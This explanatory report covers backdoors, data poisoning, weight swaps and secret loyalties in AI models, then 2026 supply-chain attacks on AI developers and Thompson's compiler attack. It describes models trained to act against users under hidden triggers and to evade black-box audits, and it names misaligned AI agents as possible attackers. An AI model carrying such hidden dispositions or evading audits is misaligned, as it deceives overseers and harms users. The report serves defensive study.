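# Hidden code planted in AI systems by outsiders and insiders: detection, removal and prevention

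## What is hidden code in an AI system, and who could plant it?

Hidden code in an AI system is code, data or an edit to the trained model that someone put there on purpose without the authority of the developer, the organisation that builds the system. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report with recommendations for the US government, describes a hypothetical case set in late 2028, when AI agents write roughly 95% of the new code at the top US technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers trick engineers at a leading AI company into revealing their passwords, work out how the company screens its training data, and fill public code repositories with material that passes the screen. The company's next coding model learns from that material. The model writes sound software for most customers, but when it finds signs of an American project, it sometimes adds a subtle security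 flaw, rarely enough that the flaws look like ordinary AI errors. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies adopt the model. The company's researchers discover the problem nine months later, when nobody can separate the safe code from the rest.

Writing alone, Banerjee, one of the two authors, calls this story unrealistic in one respect, because a model that misbehaves across all American projects would misbehave often, and someone would quite plausibly catch it in testing before release. A rarer cue, such as one obscure phrase, would be harder to detect but would affect only the projects that contain the phrase.

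Any code, data or edit of this kind is a planted change. A backdoor is a planted change that stays inactive until a trigger, which is a chosen input or circumstance, activates it. In the 2028 story, the trigger is the set of clues that a project is American. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, stresses that the planted change and the trigger are separate. A trigger may do nothing to a clean system, and someone who did not plant a backdoor may still use it.

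Matsuoka also defines the trigger mathematically, as a function T of the current input, the surroundings (such as documents and tool descriptions), the stored memory, and the state of the software around the model. The system draws its actions from a benign probability distribution when T = 0 and from a malicious one when T = 1. The attacker wants the malicious task to succeed at T = 1 and the system to perform normally at T = 0, with few accidental activations. Because T can depend on any combination of the four inputs, the number of possible triggers is enormous, and a model that passes tests in a chat window may still act maliciously inside a different product.

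### How developers make an AI system, and where a change could enter

An AI system is partly written and partly trained. Engineers write the source code that gathers data, runs the training and handles users' requests, and anyone who can edit that code can change what it does. The code relies on dependencies, which are outside software needed to build or run it. An attacker who controls a dependency can compromise the system without touching the developer's own files, and real attackers have done this. Build tools then turn the source code into the program that runs. A tampered build tool can insert code that appears nowhere in the source, so engineers who read the source won't see it.

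To train a model, developers collect text, images and code from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form the model can learn from. Data poisoning means adding examples to this material so that the model learns a behaviour its developer did not intend. The amount of data makes inspection very hard. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion learned numbers may need 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training data. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and a person who buys one of those addresses after it lapses can change what the next downloader receives.

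In pre-training, the developer runs the data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This adjusts the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The developer saves copies of them, called checkpoints, along the way. A planted change can come from the data or from someone who can alter the training program while it runs.

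Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. The developer shows it ideal answers, asks people to compare answers, and rewards the outputs they prefer. These datasets are much smaller and mostly private, so Banerjee and Aarne expect that poisoning them usually takes an insider, someone who misuses legitimate access. But some developers also train on users' "thumbs up" ratings, which outsiders can supply in bulk. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly than public data.

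Training produces a file of weights. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude edits to this file, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, less dangerous because they stand out against the saved checkpoints, though Banerjee would not be surprised if hurried companies skipped the comparison. They are more concerned about a swap, in which the attacker trains a tampered model separately and puts its weights in place of the real ones. This gets around every check on the training data. Many developers never train a model from scratch and instead start from weights that another organisation made. An attacker can offer such a starting model, which NIST classes as model poisoning.

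A developer turns a model into a product by adding a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's own), settings, content filters, a memory, and tools such as a web browser or email. Matsuoka lists stored memories, startup prompts, plug-ins and chat templates among the places that can hold a dormant rule without any change to the weights. The last stage is serving, which means running the finished system for users. Someone with access to the servers can replace the weights or the prompt after testing. Updates after release create new chances to tamper with the earlier stages. The real poisoning cases NIST lists were attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from new input while in use.

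Outside code, data, models, tools and hardware make up the supply chain. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and other agencies, also includes third-party services. Different organisations often carry out different stages, and the company whose name is on the product may have seen few of them.

### Written code and learned behaviour

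A reviewer can read a program line by line to see what it instructs the computer to do. Reviewers sometimes miss a planted line, but it is at least there to read. A large model's behavior depends on billions of weights acting together, and nobody can read through them to learn what the model will do in an American code repository. Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag an altered line of code, whereas poisoned examples leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

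Real systems mix the two. A file that holds weights can also hold ordinary malicious code, which runs when someone loads the file. Matsuoka considers this attack easier to carry out reliably, but also easier for ordinary software-security tools to detect. A system prompt is plain text, though its effect depends on the model that receives it. People can read the flaws that the coding model in the 2028 story produces, but not the habit that causes them.

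Some attacks, such as a malicious email that hijacks a clean model for one session, fall outside the subject because they plant nothing. The email's instruction becomes a backdoor if the system copies it into permanent memory, where it stays inactive until a later cue.

### Accident or design?

A model can also develop weaknesses that work like backdoors without anyone planting them. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors, which it called trojans. Its test teams built 19,264 models, roughly half of which contained a trojan. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), also describes "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from its data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut may be able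 to exploit it just like a deliberate trigger. False alarms were a problem throughout the programme, because a detector that reacts to consistent mistakes will also react to a badly trained model. The test teams had to make their models unusually accurate and robust before the detectors' scores were very informative.

An accidental flaw can closely resemble a backdoor, as a case from a commercial product shows. "Pliny the Liberator", a security researcher, publishes prompts that strip away models' safety limits, and many of them circulated on the social network X. xAI trained its Grok 4 model on data from X. According to Banerjee, a short tag containing Pliny's name was then enough to switch off the model's guardrails. The tag worked as a trigger, but no one appears to have planted it, so by the definition above this is a flaw and not a backdoor.

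It is unclear whether anyone has deliberately done the same thing to a commercial model. Banerjee and Aarne state that Pliny did so in 2025, by placing text in public repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. But Banerjee, in the solo post, knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning public repositories. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a larger event, the complete path from a dormant implant to destruction across many systems, and found no documented example. Laboratory demonstrations are common, but the public record so far contains almost no confirmed hostile use of a hidden trigger.

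### What an attacker might want

Information security divides its aims into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For an AI company, a thief who copies the weights breaches confidentiality, and an attacker who floods the data centre with traffic until it stops responding breaches availability. Integrity means freedom from unauthorised modification, so a planted change breaches it even if nothing leaks and the service never goes down. NIST's term "integrity violation" is somewhat wider, since it covers any attack that makes a system produce output that serves the attacker, including attacks through the prompt alone. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three. Outages cost revenue, so companies work to prevent them, and the research organisation RAND has already studied weight theft in detail.

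Their threat model separates sabotage from subversion. Sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less capable of independent work, or more expensive to run. They expect performance tests to reveal most sabotage, though Banerjee points out that an attack could harm real work without lowering test scores, and that a drop in scores does not identify its cause. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker, to varying degrees.

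The mildest grade is systematic ideological bias, such as a general slant towards the Chinese Communist Party. Because the slant appears everywhere, evaluators can find it by asking many political questions, even if they disagree about what a neutral answer would be. The next grade is the basic backdoor. Besides the coding model, Banerjee and Aarne imagine a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker and then fails to engage the target.

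Banerjee and Aarne rank secret loyalties as the gravest long-term threat. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. Banerjee and Aarne use the term only for a model that schemes on the attacker's behalf across many situations without needing a specific trigger. They judged that the models of the time could not do this, but that models in the near future might. Banerjee's concern assumes that training can reliably instil such a disposition and that its presence is difficult to prove. Banerjee finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly uncertain about them.

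*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "secret loyalty" more broadly, for any model that advances a specific actor's interests without the knowledge of operators, auditors and users. The model may act only when given one password, or it may look for opportunities in every conversation. It may take one fixed action or choose what to do. A secret loyalty that produces one fixed action in response to one password is also a backdoor. A preference that the developer openly documents does not count as a secret loyalty, because the public can see it and object. The group's own summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, gives an example that strictly does not count either. In July 2025, Grok 4 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before it answered some political questions. xAI, which Musk owns, called the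 behaviour unintended.

### Who could do it

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Motive | Way in | Likelihood, in their judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-states | Geopolitical rivalry, intelligence, sabotage | Network intrusion, recruited staff, suppliers | Most likely |
| Insiders | Ideology, foreign recruitment, personal grievance | Their own access to training systems and data | Moderately likely |
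| Misaligned AI agents | Goals that arose in training against the developer's intention | Access they receive in order to help build later models | No rating |
| Terrorist organisations | Political aims, military advantage | Crude poisoning of public datasets | Moderately likely to try, less likely than a state to succeed |

They leave out criminals who want money, on the ground that ransomware and theft pay better for less work.

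Banerjee and Aarne based these ratings on judgment, not on a count of incidents, and attach no probabilities to them. They rank states first because states have motive and money, and have attacked industrial control systems and nuclear programmes before. But Banerjee can name only two state operations to sabotage another country's technology: Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and a CIA scheme to pass flawed weapon designs to Iran. The best operations may never have become public, because victims and attackers both have reasons to keep quiet. Nobody can therefore check the ranking against how often such attacks occur.

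The categories also overlap. A state can recruit an employee, and a chief executive who secretly trains a company's model to serve personal ends is an insider too, because the company never authorised it. Banerjee and Aarne think executives deserve particular scrutiny, since they can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. In a separate essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee is most concerned about company leaders and states, and expects either to have an automated AI researcher do the technical work. Banerjee estimates that a secret loyalty might plausibly serve any of about 25 high-priority people, or 500 to 2,000 if one adds every insider with access to training systems. These too are rough guesses, but the list is short enough for a developer to test a model's behaviour towards each name.

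### Not found, hard to find, impossible to find

A search that finds no planted change does not prove that none exists, because a detector can always miss a trojan. Reese and colleagues mention that experiments with TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories identified no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, but they warn against reading this as a guarantee of safety.

How hard a planted change is to find depends on the search method and on what the searcher can examine. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model to push users towards extreme harmful actions in favour of one politician under narrow conditions, and to act as a normal assistant otherwise. They tried to expose the loyalty with black-box methods, which query a model without looking inside it. According to Kwon and colleagues, audits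 with realistic resources could not tell the altered models from untouched ones, and direct questioning never worked, even when the auditors knew the loyalty's general form.

A searcher with more access might have a better chance of finding a backdoor. Banerjee suggests that a developer who can guarantee that nobody has tampered with the stored training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which would reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. This would take a lot of computing power, and the developer might need to know what sort of misbehaviour to look for.

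The claim that no test can find a backdoor is mathematical and needs a proof. Such proofs exist, each for a specific kind of backdoor and searcher, under stated assumptions. Even a hundred audits that fail to find a backdoor do not prove that no test could. A proof is also not evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in a real product. In the 2028 story, the change is hard to find, but the company's own researchers find it after nine months.

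## How have attackers reached AI developers through software suppliers?

Between March and October 2026, attackers put malicious code into at least five packages or tools that AI developers use. In two of these cases, OpenAI's machines downloaded the altered software and ran the malicious code, so the attackers did not have to break into OpenAI first.

Most of this software comes from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A developer can install a package and everything it depends on with one command. Many packages can also run a script during installation, so malicious code may start before anyone has used the package.

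### How TanStack came to publish 84 malicious packages

TanStack is a family of free JavaScript libraries for building websites. One of them gets more than 12 million downloads a week, according to the security company Socket, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes. The project's maintainers published their account of the attack the same day, in *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026).

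TanStack keeps its code on GitHub, where outsiders can propose a change by editing a copy of the code and sending a "pull request", which the maintainers accept or refuse. Automated jobs on GitHub test the proposals and publish new releases. On 10 May, the attacker copied a TanStack repository and gave the copy an unrelated name so that a search for copies would miss it. The attacker labelled the malicious edit as the work of "claude", imitating Anthropic's AI model.

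The pull request arrived the next morning. GitHub held back one test job until a maintainer approved it, and nobody did. But a second job, which measured the size of the finished library, ran on every pull request without approval. This job had to build the library before measuring it, and the build ran the attacker's code.

The maintainer who wrote that job had foreseen some of the danger and limited the job to read-only permissions. Those permissions did not cover the cache, a store of downloaded files that GitHub keeps so that later jobs run faster. The release job used the same cache, and the attacker's code saved altered files there. Two minutes later, the attacker emptied the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch, so anyone who opened the pull request afterward would have seen no changes.

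The altered files stayed in the cache for almost eight hours. At 19:15 UTC a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the cache, and the attacker's code ran during the tests. TanStack uses "trusted publishing", in which npm accepts a short-lived token from the release job instead of a stored password. The attacker's code took that token from the machine's memory and sent the malicious packages directly to npm. The same thing happened minutes later, when a maintainer accepted another fix. Both times the tests failed, so the job never reached its publishing step.

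The maintainers never accepted the malicious code into the project's main source, and the attacker did not change the release job's instructions, according to *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database. Reading the source or the instructions would therefore not have exposed the attack.

Linsley argues that the attack needed three weaknesses together: a job that ran strangers' code, a cache that this job shared with the release job, and a token that any code in the release job could reach. These weaknesses were not new. A researcher had described the cache technique in 2024, and the first weakness was well known, though TanStack had not audited its jobs for it. In Lupin & Holmes' *TanStack Compromised* (2026), a security company claims that its tool flagged the whole combination on 16 April, 25 days before the attack. The claim deserves some caution because the company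 sells the tool and published the claim after the attack.

The malicious packages also carried valid attestations, which are signed statements of how, where and from what a piece of software was built. The attestations met Level 3 of SLSA, a standard for build records. According to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026), this was the first documented npm worm (malware that spreads by itself) to produce malicious packages with valid attestations. The attestations were valid because TanStack's real release job had produced the packages, so a customer who checked the attestations would have seen nothing wrong. The security company StepSecurity told Infosecurity Magazine that an attestation identifies the pipeline that built a package, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended".

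On each machine that installed it, the malware collected passwords and keys for cloud services, GitHub and npm, and sent them out through an encrypted messaging network. It then looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same code inside. The wave also reached packages from Guardrails AI and Mistral AI, a French model developer. The altered Mistral packages contained software that customers use to call the company's models, not the models themselves.

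Outside researchers reported the attack 20 to 30 minutes after the first malicious release. TanStack had no alarm of its own. Its maintainers could not withdraw most of the packages because npm does not allow this once other packages depend on them. They had to wait for npm's staff, and Linsley says this added hours when people could still install the malware. In June, GitHub stopped less trusted jobs from writing to the shared cache and, by default, from fetching strangers' code.

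### Two employee devices at OpenAI

Two OpenAI employees' devices were among the machines that downloaded the malware, as the company disclosed two days later in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). OpenAI saw unauthorised access to a limited number of internal source code repositories that the two employees could open. It confirmed that the attackers took "limited credential material" from these repositories and found that no other information or code was affected.

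The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps. A signing certificate lets a computer confirm that an app comes from the developer it names, so an attacker with OpenAI's certificates could make malware look like ChatGPT. OpenAI does not specify whether the stolen material included the certificates. It replaced them all as a precaution and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps. Apple also checks new Mac software, a process called notarisation, and OpenAI worked to block new approvals under the old certificate.

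OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. The claim about its software has the strongest support, because the company reviewed every past notarisation and checked its published software, finding no unauthorised modifications. The other claims rest on a search by OpenAI and a forensics firm it had hired, which had found nothing after two days. OpenAI does not mention model weights or training data separately, though both would normally count as intellectual property.

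The company also admitted that the two devices lacked protections it was still rolling out. After an earlier incident in March, it had begun configuring its machines to refuse very new packages and installing software that checks where packages come from. OpenAI wrote that the updated configuration would have prevented the download. The rule against new packages plausibly would have, because outsiders identified the malware within half an hour. Checking attestations of the package's origin would probably not have been enough on its own.

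### Axios and LiteLLM

The March incident involved Axios, a popular JavaScript library for sending web requests. On 31 March, attackers took over a maintainer's npm account and published two versions with an extra dependency that gave them remote access to Windows, Mac and Linux machines. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069. The malicious versions were available for about three hours, and the first infection came 89 seconds after publication, according to Hackread's *OpenAI Rotates macOS Certificates Following Axios Supply Chain Breach*.

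The automated job that signs OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran one of these versions. The job had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, the coding tool Codex and the Atlas browser. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not obtain the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the certificate entered the job. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. It blamed its own configuration, which used a movable version label instead of a fixed version and set no minimum age for new packages. It found no altered software in this case either.

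On 24 March, a week before the Axios attack, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program use models from many different companies. They probably got in through Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM ran during its release process to check software for known weaknesses. A criminal group called TeamPCP had stolen an access token from Trivy through a badly configured GitHub job of the same kind as TanStack's. On 19 March the group used the token to tamper with 76 of the 77 version labels under which other projects ran the scanner, according to Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise*. Every project that then ran Trivy risked exposing its own credentials. Akamai traces the LiteLLM attack to credentials stolen this way, and links a later attack on Telnyx, a communications library, to the same campaign. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes the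 Trivy link as the project's belief rather than a finding.

The attackers uploaded the malicious LiteLLM versions directly to PyPI, and the source code on GitHub stayed clean. One version ran its malicious code whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. The code collected passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets. On systems that manage many machines together, it also tried to install itself on every machine.

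FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI, after one of its engineers noticed a problem. A plugin in the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. A bug in the malware made it start copies of itself without limit until the machine crashed, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Hundreds of automated accounts then flooded a GitHub discussion of the attack with spam, and someone using the owner's account closed it.

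The sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Integrity360, a security company, says FutureSearch discovered the problem at 11:48 and PyPI blocked the packages at 13:38, about three hours after the first release. The longer figure is more plausible, because the shorter one would mean PyPI blocked the packages before FutureSearch discovered the problem. LiteLLM itself says anyone who installed the library before 16:00 may be affected. Users of its official server image were safe, because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies.

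Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Wiz attributes the TanStack attack to TeamPCP too, with high confidence. Datadog Security Labs considers the Axios attack unrelated to that group. TeamPCP appears to want credentials, which is consistent with Banerjee and Aarne's decision to exclude profit-seeking criminals from their threat model. But a group that steals credentials can pass them to other attackers, and Akamai notes that a ransomware group has announced a partnership with TeamPCP.

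### Tensorlake and the Claude Code extension

The two attacks in October used products made for people who work with AI. Tensorlake sells isolated environments where customers can run AI agents without risk to their other systems. Customers install an npm package to use the service, and it has about 12,000 downloads a week. On 7 October, someone pushed malicious files into the project's main source code under a maintainer's name. A day later, the project's own release job published them as version 0.5.144, according to StepSecurity's analysis in The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026).

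The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) that researchers detected the package about 11 minutes after publication. By then, the malicious files had been in the public source code for a day. The attack bypassed Tensorlake's isolation technology because customers install the package on their ordinary machines, where they keep their passwords and keys.

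The malware stole credentials and the configuration files of several AI coding tools. It also added settings files to the victim's other projects, so that it would run again when someone opened one of them in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Another part repeatedly checked whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If the victim cancelled the token, the malware would run further code from the attacker, probably to destroy files. This part fits the definition of a backdoor. Its trigger is the step that most victims would take first, so it is safer to disconnect and clean the machine before cancelling the token.

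On 29 October, Cursor's marketplace for add-ons offered a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Cursor said it was available from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected up to 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. The attacker had used access to Cursor's marketplace to publish it under Anthropic's verified name, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026). Users who checked the publisher's name would therefore have seen the right one. Anthropic confirmed to Microsoft, which analysed the code, that Anthropic's systems were not compromised, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026).

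Phorion, a Mac security company, found the tampering. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added the attacker's key to the machine's list of keys accepted for remote login, and opened a connection through which the attacker could log in. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 stored settings that looked like passwords or keys. Phorion's chief executive explained in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) that the attacker could tell from the names which victims were worth returning to.

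News reports called the hidden login a "backdoor", a common use of the word in computer security. Unlike the backdoors defined earlier, it did not wait for a trigger. On most machines it failed because it needed administrator rights that the extension lacked. Removing the extension did not remove the scripts it had left behind. According to Menow's *Claude Code : deux versions piégées sur Cursor*, early reports named a different marketplace, Open VSX, until Phorion corrected its account on 31 October.

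### What the attackers reached

| Case (2026) | Way in | Time exposed | Who noticed | What the attackers reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 24 March | Credentials probably stolen through the Trivy scanner | 40 minutes or about 3 hours, depending on the source | A FutureSearch engineer | Credentials on machines that installed it |
| Axios, 31 March | A maintainer's npm account | About 3 hours | OpenAI names no discoverer | OpenAI's signing job for Mac apps |
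| TanStack, 11 May | A pull request and a shared cache | 20 to 30 minutes until the first report, hours more until removal | Outside researchers | Two OpenAI devices and repositories that held signing certificates |
| Tensorlake, 8 October | Files added under a maintainer's name | 11 minutes until detection, after a day in the source code | Security researchers | Credentials on machines that installed it |
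| Claude Code extension, 29 October | Access to Cursor's marketplace | About 11 hours | Phorion | Machines of up to 5,000 users |

Attackers have gotten their code onto AI developers' machines, and at OpenAI they came close to the keys used to sign its apps. But no company has disclosed that any of these attacks altered a frontier model, its training data or its weights. Most of the malware collected whatever credentials it could find and showed no sign of targeting models specifically.

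To plant a change in a model, an attacker would have to go further, for example by using a stolen credential to edit the training code or replace a file of weights. None of the five cases shows an attempt at this at an AI company. The TanStack attack did lead to unauthorised edits at Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. The company replaced the credentials it believed the malware had exposed but missed one. Three days after the infection, an intruder used a leaked credential for an automated account to edit the company's code, and began copying all its repositories the same day. Grafana Labs later reversed the edits, and the security company Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in the code customers receive, according to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

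OpenAI may well have cleaned up more thoroughly than Grafana Labs, but it gave its assurances only two days after the attack. At that point, Grafana Labs would also have described its clean-up as complete, wrongly. Attackers compromised Microsoft's Durable Task project repeatedly, which is another reason not to declare an incident over too early.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

Grafana Labs learned of the theft from a ransom demand, which the intruder published on the evening of 15 May, more than a day after the copying began. The company's security team saw it the next morning. A spy would have made no demand, and the company might then have discovered the theft much later or not at all.

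Luck also helped expose other attacks. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware because a bug crashed a computer. Linsley considers TanStack lucky because the malware broke the project's tests, and thinks a more careful attacker could have kept publishing unnoticed for hours longer. The attacker had also reused a publicly known script, which made the malware quicker to recognise.

This produces a selection effect, meaning the known cases differ systematically from the full set because of how they became known. Suppose that in one year attackers carry out 100 clumsy attacks and 100 careful ones, and defenders notice 90 of the clumsy ones and 10 of the careful ones. The public record would then contain nine clumsy attacks for every careful one, although the two were equally common. Nobody can correct the record for this bias, because the real detection rates are unknown. The exposure times in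 the table have the same bias, because an undiscovered attack has no end date.

The public record also depends on which incidents companies disclose. OpenAI could hardly have kept either incident secret, because it had to ask all its Mac users to update their apps. A company that finds an unauthorised edit in its private training code may not need to tell anyone.

Public registries are also unusually well watched. Security companies examine new npm packages within minutes and compete to report malicious ones first, which helps explain why Tensorlake's package lasted such a short time. Outsiders cannot inspect an AI company's internal repositories or stored weights as closely, so the lack of known attacks there is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a public package. It is also not evidence that hidden attacks have happened.

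The selection effect also limits one of the most popular defences, waiting before adopting a new release. Since July, GitHub's automatic update tool has by default waited until a release is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. A three-day wait would have avoided all four malicious npm and PyPI releases in the table, because someone else found each of them within hours, but it would not stop a malicious package that goes unnoticed for more than three days.

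## Why can code review miss a planted change?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before it becomes part of a program. The reviewer usually sees a "diff", a list of the lines of source code that the change would add or remove. But customers run the product that a build process makes from the source, and in the TanStack attack the malicious code entered during the build.

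Many programs also pass through a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor. The compiled file is much harder to read. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) explain in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* that compilers remove the names of functions and variables and reorder instructions for speed. Reviewers therefore read the source code and assume that the compiled file matches it. That assumption is even less safe for an AI model, because nobody can read its weights.

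### Ken Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, argued against this assumption in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His argument has three steps.

Thompson begins with the harmless puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such programs exist, and they can contain any amount of extra text, which they also print.

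Programmers write the C compiler in C, so they need the existing compiler to make the next one. In Thompson's example, a programmer adds a new symbol, "\v", for a character whose code number is 11. The programmer writes the number into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the number in the source with "\v" itself, because the installed compiler already supplies the 11. Every later version of the compiler still contains the number, although it no longer appears in the source.

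Thompson then replaces the number with something malicious. One addition to the compiler recognises the source of Unix's login program and compiles it so that it also accepts a password Thompson knows. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so a second addition recognises the source of the compiler itself and uses the self-copying trick to insert both additions into the new compiler. Thompson compiles the altered source once, installs the result and removes both additions from the source. From then on, the source of both the compiler and the login program is clean, but every login program the compiler produces accepts Thompson's password.

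David Wheeler reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (ACSAC 2005) that Thompson carried out this attack on another system, whose owners never found out. Thompson had read about the idea in an Air Force security review. Wheeler credits Karger and Schell with publishing it in 1974.

The demonstration shows that a compiled program can contain a backdoor even when its source and its compiler's source are both clean. Reading source code, however carefully, therefore can't show that a program is safe unless the reader also has grounds to trust the compiler. The demonstration doesn't establish Thompson's broader moral that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", because the hidden code is still in the compiler's executable file, where someone who examines the machine instructions might find it. Thompson expected such searches to get harder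 at lower levels, down to the instructions built into a processor, but didn't prove that they must fail. The attacker also has to get the altered compiler installed once, and the hidden code may stop working if the programs it targets change too much.

### Comparing one build with another

Wheeler's reply to Thompson is diverse double-compiling, a test that uses an unrelated compiler to check the suspect one. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), describes the test and gives a formal proof.

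Suppose the suspect compiler is a 1,040-kilobyte file. Its developers say they made it by compiling its published source with the compiler itself, but 40 of those kilobytes are hidden code that isn't in the source. The tester first compiles the published source with the unrelated compiler. The result might be 1,300 kilobytes, because the unrelated compiler produces bulkier instructions, but it does everything the source describes and lacks the hidden code. The tester then uses this bulkier version to compile the same source again. Because it follows the same rules as a clean copy of the suspect compiler, it produces the same 1,000-kilobyte file that a clean copy would. If the suspect compiler had been clean, its file would have been identical to this one, bit for bit, but it is 40 kilobytes longer.

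Wheeler concludes that when the files are identical and certain assumptions hold, the suspect compiler corresponds to its published source. The unrelated compiler may be slow or otherwise faulty, but it must be able to compile the source and must not contain the same planted code. Compiling the same source must always give the same output, and the tester needs a computer that reports the comparison accurately. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a date that the compiler writes into the file. A match does not show that the source is harmless, so someone still has to read it.

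The test works on real compilers. Wheeler's dissertation defence slides (2009) list demonstrations on three, including GCC, which many Linux programs depend on. Gadi Evron (2009) noted on a security mailing list that the problem of trust continues above and below the compiler until people take something on faith. Wheeler answered that a tester can count other components as part of the "compiler" and check them too. The tester must still trust whatever lies outside the components checked.

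Reproducible builds apply the same kind of comparison to ordinary programs. A build is reproducible if compiling the same source always produces an identical file. Developers achieve this by fixing the versions of the compiler and the dependencies, and removing anything that varies, such as the time of the build. Other people can then build the program on their own machines and compare the result with the file the developer distributes. If someone has tampered with the developer's build machine, the files will differ. TanStack's malicious packages would probably have failed such a check, since building the clean public source on a clean machine would not have produced them.

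Reproducible builds reveal tampering only if people rebuild the program and at least one of them has an uncompromised machine. If they all use the same tampered compiler, their files will match and contain the same backdoor, so reproducible builds alone don't detect the compiler attack Thompson described. The rebuilders must also start from the source that reviewers read. In 2024, one widely used project published two versions of its source that differed in a crucial place.

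### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux, used it, according to an analysis cited in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). The project kept its source in a public repository and published each release as an archive for others to compile. Two releases, from late February and 9 March 2024, contained a backdoor that let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

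Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, in compressed files that looked like test files. Patrakov (2024) confirmed this in a reply on the oss-security mailing list and linked to the files. A diff shows nothing readable for such files. Another part of the backdoor was only in the release archives. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) points out that someone looking at the repository would have seen nothing wrong, while anyone who downloaded an archive got the compromised code.

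A reproducible build would not have exposed the backdoor, because everyone who rebuilt the program from the release archive would have gotten the same backdoor. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the addition, but release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference alone was not suspicious.

Andres Freund, an engineer, found the backdoor while investigating odd symptoms on machines running Debian's development version, not while reviewing XZ's code. Over several weeks, he had noticed that remote logins used too much processor time and that a tool that checks how programs use memory reported errors. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), posted on 29 March, Freund writes that he first suspected someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then found the malicious code in the original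 project. If the backdoor had run faster, he might have had no reason to look.

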